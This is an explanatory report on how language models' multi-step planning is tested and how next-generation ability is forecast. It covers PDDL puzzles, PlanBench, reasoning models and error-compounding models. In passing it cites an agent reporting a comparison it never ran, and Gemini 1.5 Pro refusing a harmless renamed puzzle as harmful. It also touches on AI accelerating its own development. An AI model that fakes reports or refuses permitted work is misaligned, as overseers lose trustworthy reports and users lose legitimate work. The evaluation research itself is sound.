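# Measuring multi-step planning in language models and forecasting the next generation's ability

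## What counts as planning, and what a new generation changes

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Developers also connect models to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, and let them work towards a goal over many turns. A model used this way is called an agent. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, passes its commands to the tools, stores its notes and supplies its standing instructions. An agent has to plan when its task has many steps that must be done in a workable order. Evaluators want to know how long a task today's models can plan and complete, and how much more the next generation will manage.

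A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a score, and the training procedure makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024, as Lee notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Within a year, developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A "generation" loosely means the models that the leading developers offer at about the same time, and the next generation is whatever replaces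 them.

### Choosing, executing, revising

Suppose a company wants to move its customer-order database to a new server and can close its web shop for at most an hour. Someone has to find every program that uses the data, set up the new server, copy the data, add the orders that arrived during the copying, compare the two copies, switch the programs to the new server, and wipe the old disk.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and only part of the order is fixed. The search for programs can come before or after setting up the new machine, but the wiping must come after the comparison. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) represents these ordering constraints as a graph, with an arrow from one action to another whenever the second needs something the first brings about.

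*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses "planning" more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean deciding which steps to take and in what order. It calls carrying out those steps "execution". A third ability is adapting the steps when circumstances differ from what the plan assumed. *Plan-and-Act* (2025), which describes a system with separate components for planning and acting, includes this ability among the things an agent must do.

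The migration can fail at each of these points:

- Choosing: the agent draws up a tidy plan that leaves out the nightly billing program. Every command succeeds, the billing program goes on writing to the old server, and at the end of the month invoices are missing.
- Executing: the plan is right and calls for copying and comparing 300 tables. At table 212 the agent mistypes a name, or reports a comparison that it never ran.
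- Revising: the new disk fills up when two thirds of the data is across. The agent issues the same copy command again, or goes ahead with the switch on a partial copy, when it should have found more space or called the switch off for the night.

In all of these cases the company ends up with missing records, so a test that checks only the end state would give each of them a zero. To find out what went wrong, evaluators have to design tests that hold some of the abilities fixed.

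To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge needed to carry it out. They supplied a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word from the plan, and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models answered directly, without written working. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns fewer than half the runs of Qwen3-32B, the best model in the experiment, were still free of error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial, and an agent with 300 tables to copy would write a script. A script moves much of the execution into an ordinary program, though the agent still has to call the right script at the right moment.

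A model can understand its surroundings well and still choose its actions badly. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, tested models on two separate tasks in a small simulated world: predicting where a given sequence of actions would lead, and producing a sequence that reached a goal. The three strongest models predicted correctly more than 90% of the time at the first attempt, but they did worse at planning. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the goal in 77% of tasks and Kimi-K2.5 in 75%, and plans failed more often as the distance to the goal grew. Ignorance of the rules is very unlikely to explain Kimi-K2.5's failures, since it still correctly predicted the outcome of 93% of sequences of 26 or more actions. Opus 4.6 predicted only 77% of those long sequences correctly, so some of its plans may have failed because it mispredicted where the actions would lead.

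Agents sometimes choose badly because they don't look far enough ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) covers environments without randomness, where failures come from the agent's own choices. Agents that scored each next step on its own left the correct path early and rarely returned to it. Those that tried out continuations before committing to a step stayed on the path much longer. In the migration, an agent that judges each step on its own might wipe the old disk early, because doing so frees up a machine and looks like progress at the time.

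Testing whether a model can revise its plan requires a task in which something breaks. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports success rates with and without disruptions to the agent's tools. MiniMax-M2.7 completed an average of 55.5% of tasks when everything worked, and between 9% and 44% under four kinds of disruption. In one comparison from the paper, the successful model retried a failed tool and recovered, while the other called it only once and left the later stages of the job incomplete.

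A good revision is harder to define than a correct sum. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* treats revision as a choice between repairing the existing plan, making a new one and giving up. A new plan may be better in itself, but it discards more of the old one. In one travel-planning experiment that the paper cites, replanning changed six to nine slots of an itinerary, while a repair changed one or two. Other people may have approved the old plan or arranged their own work around it, as the company's engineers will have done once the shop's closing hour is announced. A good revision also need not resemble a human plan, so grading revisions by that resemblance can show a decline even when the agent does better. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents revised their natural-language plans after exploring a site. The share of plans that perfectly matched human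 ones fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals.

How often an agent should reconsider its plan is also unsettled. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an experiment in which agents that committed to a complete plan and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh before every action. The agents that planned ahead used a third to a half as much text. The tasks were well-defined data work, so the result may not carry over to less predictable operations.

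Some tests do not separate the three abilities cleanly. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write a plan and then hand it to an ordinary step-by-step agent built on the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out the declared steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 12% and 68% of runs passed. Agents followed long plans least often. On a benchmark of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 39% of its plans of four or five steps and 6% of those with more than ten. Some of the failures may be sensible revisions, which the program cannot distinguish from lapses. But when the researchers replaced the ordinary agent with software that enforced the chosen style of planning, success on a benchmark of simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%,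 which suggests that many of the departures were lapses. On real software repairs the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%.

Oota and colleagues also measured separately how well models choose a style of planning. They ran every task under each of four styles (a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a division into subgoals, and a search among several plans) to find out which would have worked. On every benchmark, all three models would have done better using the best single style throughout than they did with their own choices. None of the models was at the frontier in 2026, so the method matters more here than the percentages.

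### Why a measurement goes out of date

A new generation of models can improve one of these abilities a lot and leave another almost unchanged. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 failed after a few steps when it had to answer in a single turn without written working, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results measure only execution, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would have accounted for the billing program.

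Reinforcement learning accounts for part of this unevenness because it works best where a program can check the answer. In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expanded its tests to include tasks that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

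So a score describes one model in one scaffold, and the model may not stay current for long. In mid-November 2026, Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #195* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Hydrogen and Neon as recent arrivals. Testing takes time and staff, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results may come some time after a release, or not at all. Outsiders also can't test the newest models. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, as METR learned in an 11-week investigation summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

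Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it no longer separates them. Evaluators then replace it with a harder one, but they cannot compare the new scores directly with the old ones, a problem described in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Retesting the old models on the new benchmark would connect the two sets of scores, but only while those models are still available. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it could re-measure only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and partly because the oldest needed a different scaffold (METR, 2026). In a progress report a month later, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that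 the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Who needs a forecast

Developers need a forecast because safeguards take time to build, and a company that waits for the measurement before starting on them will be late. Anthropic wants stronger protection against theft of its models, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, to be in place before AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 the company did not believe it had reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was a speed-up of about two times, with a range from 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

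Some of the harms that outside evaluators worry about could happen inside a company before it releases anything. METR therefore focused mostly on models that did not yet exist in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extrapolated the trend in capabilities to assess the risk from further development over the next six months, assuming no break in the trend.

Governments work more slowly than either. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, was meant to appear once a year, but Bengio and colleagues, who lead it, published an update early because so much had changed since January 2025. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that METR's researchers similarly describe their purpose as finding out what is happening in time for policymakers and the public to make good decisions.

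### Trend and jump

METR's condition separates capability jumps from expected gains, a distinction that forecasting of this kind depends on. A capability jump is a gain larger than the earlier trend predicted. If a quantity has doubled every four months for two years, another doubling in the next four months is a large gain between generations but not a jump. To identify a jump, a forecaster needs to know the earlier trend and have some idea of how precise the new measurement is.

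The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much precision matters. In February 2026, METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. On the existing trend, a doubling every four months, the figure would have grown by a factor of about 1.4, to roughly eight and a half hours. But as Lee points out, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes both the trend value and a result slightly worse than GPT-5.2's. There may have been a jump, but this measurement is too imprecise to establish one.

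The evidence is better for GPT-6 Astra on tasks done without written reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, forecasters gave 2028 as the median date for passing a time horizon of seven minutes and expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model, released in September 2026, at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set, but even the bottom of the wider range, eight minutes, is above the seven minutes forecast for 2028.

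A jump can also be the start of a faster trend, and a forecaster who confuses the two will be further off each year. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out a single step up at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, though the public models alone could support that reading. After a single step, a forecaster could just shift the old trend line up, but at 1.9 times the old rate, two years bring almost four years of the earlier progress. The cause of the change is disputed. METR attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI and rules out faster growth in training compute. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of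 Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes a good part of it to higher spending and other inputs.

Evaluators first choose what to test, run and score the test, and check whether the score overstates or understates the model's ability. They then put the result on a scale that will still be usable when the test is obsolete, and compare it with real work. Finally, they use the result to forecast the next generation's ability and decide when to test again.

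## Testing planning on problems with checkable solutions

If a puzzle has complete and exact rules, a short program can check a plan by applying its actions in order and testing whether they reach the goal. An engineer reading a plan for the database migration can't be sure it will work, because the outcome depends on programs and disks that the plan may not mention. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have spent decades collecting puzzles with exact rules and building classical planners, which are programs that use the rules to search for a plan. Evaluators now use these puzzles and planners to test language models. The prompt contains everything the model needs to know, every action has exactly its stated effect, and nothing breaks halfway. A failure therefore comes from a badly chosen action or a slip in writing the plan out, and the tests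 don't measure the ability to revise a plan.

### A small task, worked by hand

Researchers write these puzzles in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can be true in a small world and the actions that change them. The task file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that must be true at the end.

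Blocksworld, the most familiar domain, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one. In PDDL, unstacking looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
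```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks, and a block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The precondition lists the facts that must be true before the action. The effect lists the facts that the action makes true and, after "not", those it makes false.

Formally, a state *s* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts that it adds, add(*a*), and facts that it deletes, del(*a*). It can run in *s* only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it then produces the new state

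*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is valid if every action can run in the state the previous one left and the last state contains all the goal facts.

One task comes from *PlanBench*, a benchmark by Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022). The red block is on the blue one and the yellow block is on the orange one. Blue and orange are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have orange on red, and the shortest plan has four steps:

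| Step | Action | What must hold | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | yellow is on orange and clear; hand is empty | hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2 | put down yellow | hand holds yellow | yellow is on the table and clear; hand is empty |
| 3 | pick up orange | orange is on the table and clear; hand is empty | hand holds orange |
| 4 | stack orange on red | hand holds orange; red is clear | orange is on red; hand is empty |

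Suppose a model leaves out step 2. After the first action the hand is still holding the yellow block, but picking up orange requires an empty hand. This unmet precondition makes the plan invalid from that point on, even if the remaining steps look sensible. VAL, the validator most of these studies use, finds such errors automatically and reports the unmet condition. A plan can also fail even if every action in it can run. For example, a plan that stopped after step 2 would break no rule but would leave orange on the table.

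GPT-4 solved this task in six steps because it also took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table, which was unnecessary. The plan was still valid, and most tests would count it as correct because they accept any plan that works. Specialists call this satisficing planning, as opposed to optimal planning, where only a plan with the fewest possible steps counts.

PlanBench also includes the same task with different names. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack", "stack" becomes "overcome", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The solution is then to feast object d from object c, succumb d, attack c, and overcome c from a. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. All three versions are equally easy for a classical planner, because it treats names as arbitrary labels. A language model, however, loses the benefit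 of having trained on many texts about stacking blocks. Drew McDermott, one of PDDL's creators, introduced such obfuscated tasks into the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing the domain.

### Running the test

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a larger test of this kind, and in 2026 they extended it to newer models. Their procedure has six steps:

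1. Choose the domains. They took eight from the International Planning Competition of 2023. Besides Blocksworld, these include operating a lift, delivering packages, pushing boxes around a grid (the puzzle game Sokoban) and making sandwiches for children with allergies.
2. Generate fresh tasks. A program produced 45 per domain, 360 in all, so that the models were unlikely to have met them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan that the classical planner LAMA found for any of them has 1,194 steps.
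3. Prompt the model. It receives the domain file, the task file, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It has one attempt and no tools.
4. Check the answer with VAL. The score, called coverage, is the number of tasks with a valid plan.
5. Give the same tasks to classical planners. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each.
6. Replace all the names with random strings and repeat the test.

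The ban on tools matters because a model with a command line could install a classical planner and use it to search for a solution. The score would then measure how well the model translates a problem into PDDL, which is useful to know but is a different ability from planning.

Some failures have little to do with planning. PlanBench marks an answer wrong if the program that reads it can't find a plan. OpenAI's o1-preview didn't always keep to the required format, so Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, had a second model translate its plans into PDDL before checking them. The wording of a task can also affect the score. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld tasks described in English but only 106 of the same tasks in PDDL. Gemini 1.5 Pro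 refused to attempt the disguised version and claimed that an answer would be harmful, perhaps because of words like "attack" and "pain". Using random strings in place of those words avoids this problem.

Because of choices like these, percentages from different studies are rarely directly comparable. *On Planning Through LLMs*, by Putelli, Rossetti and colleagues, points out that studies with the same basic set-up differ in what information they give the model, how they use classical planners and how they evaluate the results. A trend across generations is trustworthy only if old and new models are tested on the same tasks with the same prompt.

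### The case that language models can't plan

The most determined sceptics have been a group at Arizona State University around Subbarao Kambhampati and Karthik Valmeekam, who also built PlanBench. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model spends a fixed amount of calculation on each token (a word or piece of a word), however hard the question is, while planning problems differ enormously in how much searching they need. They conclude that a model that answers straight away can't be searching in any principled sense. It must be doing something closer to retrieval, in which it recalls plans and fragments of plans from its training text and adapts them to the case at hand.

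If the plans come from memory, changing the names should hurt performance, even though the problem is logically the same. This prediction held up well for the models of the time. GPT-4 had solved 210 of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks in English, but it solved one of the 600 with misleading names and none with random names. The problems had only three to five blocks, and when the researchers gave 50 people one task each, 39 found a valid plan.

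If a model retrieves plans, it should also be no better at checking them than at making them, since it has no procedure for either. GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at producing them on graph colouring, where the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. For many problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so optimists had hoped that a model could propose a plan, spot the error and try again. But letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes passed over a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

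The obvious remedies didn't help much either. Asking GPT-4 to track the state of the blocks in writing raised its score by only eight tasks out of 600. After extra training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved about 20% of the test problems.

Kambhampati and colleagues, who are sceptical that models can plan, argue that papers reporting otherwise often confuse knowledge about plans with executable plans. A model can write a plausible wedding plan because it has read about many weddings and because nobody checks whether a later step undoes an earlier one. In other studies, the subgoals never interfere with one another, or a person keeps pointing out mistakes until the model's plan is correct, in which case the person may be doing the planning. They count a model as planning only if it can assemble known actions so that none destroys what another needs, which is the ability PlanBench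 measures.

They still saw a use for language models in planning, and proposed pairing the model with a sound checker. In this setup, called LLM-Modulo, the model suggests plans and the checker returns the errors until a plan passes. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 with feedback from VAL solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld tasks that it had previously failed, after an average of 3.7 rounds. Even exact error messages helped little when misleading names replaced the familiar words, and GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50 tasks.

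But the argument from fixed calculation applies only to models that answer directly, and this gap became important within months. A model that first writes thousands of tokens of working does more calculation on some problems than on others, and the argument doesn't rule out that this working amounts to a search.

### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first serious test of that gap. Valmeekam and colleagues ran it on the same 600 tasks, and it solved 97.8% of them. It solved 52.8% of the version with misleading names and 37.3% of a new version with random strings, where earlier models had scored almost nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues described the change as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning, which was a concession because they had been the strongest critics of the earlier models.

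The improvement had limits. On 110 larger Blocksworld tasks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%, even with the names intact. The researchers also altered 100 tasks so that no plan could reach the goal. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible, gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan for the rest. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an earlier report on the same model, found that the length of the model's working didn't track how much search a problem required, which would be surprising if the working were a search.

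Fast Downward, a standard classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in about an eighth of a second each on a personal computer, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average and cost about $42 per 100 tasks. Putting o1-preview in a loop with a checker raised its score on the larger tasks from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds, so it made much better use of corrections than GPT-4 had.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple then argued that reasoning models also fail once problems become large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time: Blocksworld, Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Checker Jumping involves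 swapping two sets of pieces along a line, and River Crossing involves ferrying pairs of people across in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. The researchers compared models with and without written reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, over 25 samples at each size, and checked every move in a simulator.

On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which differed between puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles grew, although they were well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. They conclude that these models had not learned a general method for solving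 planning problems.

Within weeks, critics replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the experiment had partly measured something other than planning. They noted that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi solution is very long but each move is trivial to work out. Length alone can also make success impossible. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens per answer, or fewer than two tokens per move. When the critics asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, the models almost always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens. The critics call these tests preliminary, and the models had surely seen the program, a standard beginners' exercise, so the result is better evidence about the fairness of the original test than about planning.

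*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the River Crossing tasks had no solution, a second fault that is harder to dispute than the first. Under these rules, six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, so every model was bound to score zero on those tasks.

These objections invalidate the results on the largest Hanoi towers and the largest crossings, but not those on Checker Jumping, where 20 pieces need only 120 moves and every size has a solution. The models of early 2025 probably did break down on puzzles well within their output limits. The paper's weak step was inferring a lasting limitation of reasoning models from this, because an experiment on one generation can't show where the next one will fail.

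### The results from 2025 and 2026

Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with classical planners on 360 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5, released four months after GPT-4.1, solved 205. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 is a reasoning model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model they tested, solved 245, and the best of the classical planners solved 234.

| Model or planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
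|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

The lead of 11 tasks, or 3 percentage points, is too small to show that the model plans better than the planner. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points if we treat the two results as independent samples. Attempting each task only once also adds noise. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 28 with random strings as names, and the random strings are unlikely to have helped.

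Totals also hide large differences between domains. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA solved 204, but GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, while LAMA solved 15. GPT-5 also did much better at making sandwiches. Without those two domains, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. LAMA solved 34 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 14 for GPT-5. An evaluator who had chosen four different domains could have reported a clear win for either planner, so the scores for each domain deserve more attention than the total.

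The results with random names are better evidence of whether models plan than the ranking is. When random strings replaced the original names, GPT-4 solved no tasks, DeepSeek R1 solved about 40% fewer, GPT-5 about a quarter fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. A model that solves 231 tasks written in random strings can't simply be recalling familiar wording. The models from 2025 already produced several plans with more than 500 steps, in which a single wrong action would have made the whole plan invalid.

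Obfuscation doesn't always hide the domain, however. Corrêa and colleagues examined the models' reasoning traces and found that a model could recognise the familiar domain behind the random strings. Renaming leaves the structure unchanged, and the pattern of preconditions and effects across four actions is almost certainly enough to identify Blocksworld. The model can then translate the names back and use what it knows about stacking blocks. To rule that out, evaluators would need domains that are new in structure as well as in name. The score is still informative, because the model needs some abstract reasoning to recognise the domain and must then build a correct plan for a task it hasn't seen. But it doesn't show how well the model would plan in a world whose rules resemble nothing in its training.

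Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost as many tasks with random names as with ordinary ones, but it used many more reasoning tokens. Classical planners need much less hardware than language models. LAMA ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents a task counting both versions. That is a low price for a test, but far more than a planner costs. A company that can write its problem in PDDL should normally use a planner.

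The strong claim that language models can't plan no longer fits these results, at least for problems of this kind. But the sceptics are still right that a model can return a wrong plan without any sign of error, whereas a sound planner returns a correct plan or none. Corrêa and colleagues make the same point and rely on VAL to guarantee correctness.

### Looking for plans inside the model

All of this evidence comes from what models write, but interpretability research can also look for planning in the calculations inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, includes a study of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The researchers gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it". They found that before the model wrote the first word of the second line, it had internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit",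 two possible rhymes for the end of that line. The model then wrote a line leading up to "rabbit".

To test whether this activity mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". So the model had picked the last word in advance and chosen the words before it to lead there, without writing out any intermediate steps.

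This is good evidence that a language model can plan beyond its next word, but much weaker evidence about planning in the PDDL sense. The model planned one line ahead towards a single goal, and almost any sensible sequence of words would have reached it. A couplet has no equivalent of a precondition that an earlier action can destroy. The experiment shows that a model can represent a goal and choose words that lead to it, but not that it can search through interacting steps.

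### Harder kinds of planning

The 360 tasks all belong to classical planning, with one agent, complete information, and actions whose results are certain. They are also all satisficing tasks, meaning that any valid plan counts as a solution. Optimal planning, which requires the shortest plan, is harder for both models and evaluators. VAL can confirm that a plan works, but to check that it is the shortest, an evaluator needs to know the length of the shortest plan. In Blocksworld, a reasonable plan can be found quickly, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows. PlanBench can include optimal planning because its tasks are small. For towers of several hundred blocks, the evaluator may not know the shortest length.

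Real operations also involve time and quantities. The company's web shop can close for at most an hour, some of the copying can run in parallel, and the new disk has limited space. As *TESS* (2026) notes, extensions of PDDL cover durations, numbers, uncertain outcomes and incomplete information, but most systems that combine language models with classical planning still handle only small classical problems. A good score on the 360 tasks therefore doesn't show whether a model would keep the migration within the hour.

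Many researchers no longer ask the model for the plan itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses several language-model agents to turn a plain English request into PDDL, including any time limits or demands for an optimal solution, which a classical planner then solves. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a small, specially trained model writes the PDDL and the classical planner Fast Downward finds the plan. This was more reliable across three domains than having models plan directly, but the comparison is uneven because only one side had a planner to do the searching. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the model instead writes Python code that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A conventional search uses those estimates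 to find a plan, so every plan it returns is correct.

Such systems matter for forecasting because agents can use them in real work. A model that scores poorly without tools may do well once it can call a planner, provided that it describes the problem correctly. If it leaves the nightly billing program out of the PDDL file, the planner will return a plan that is valid for that file and VAL will approve it, but invoices will still go missing when the plan is carried out.

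## How errors add up over many steps

A correct plan can still fail if the agent makes a mistake while carrying it out, and a longer plan gives it more chances to make one. Suppose the company's agent has 300 tables to copy and gets each one right 99% of the time. It will finish without an error in about 5% of attempts. If it gets each table right 99.9% of the time, that rises to 74%.

### The simplest model

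Step reliability, *p*, is the probability that a model gets a step right, given that the earlier ones went right. To complete *n* steps without an error, the model has to succeed *n* times in a row, so we multiply the *n* reliabilities together. If they are all equal, the probability of success is

*P*(*n*) = *p*ⁿ.

To find the length that the model completes half the time, we set *p*ⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

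*n*₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Step reliability | Steps completed half the time | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 34 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 99% |

When *p* is close to 1, *n*₅₀ is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues named their paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for this effect. A rise in *p* from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but multiplies the achievable length by ten, which is one reason abilities can seem to arrive suddenly. They offer the formula only as an aid to intuition, because it assumes that *p* stays the same throughout a task and that a model never repairs a mistake.

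### Half-lives

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford therefore measures a task's length by the minutes a person would need for it. He assumes that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each of those minutes, a constant hazard λ. If we cut a task of *t* minutes into *m* equal pieces, the agent survives each piece with probability 1 − λ*t*/*m*, and all of them with probability (1 − λ*t*/*m*)ᵐ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

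*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*).

Radioactive decay follows the same law, so each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model makes a prediction that evaluators can check. The length at which an agent succeeds with probability *s* is −ln *s* / λ. When we divide the 80% length by the 50% length, λ cancels out:

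*T*₈₀ / *T*₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

Three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, all succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), so the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length. The 99% length should be about 1/69 of it. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, while a constant failure rate predicts 19 minutes at 80%. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. The fit was worse for people. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the average may combine people of different ability.

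By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*c*)ᵏ), where *c* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1 and falls during a task if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% length of ten hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% length of nearly nine minutes, while the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about 20 times higher. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% lengths with any confidence.

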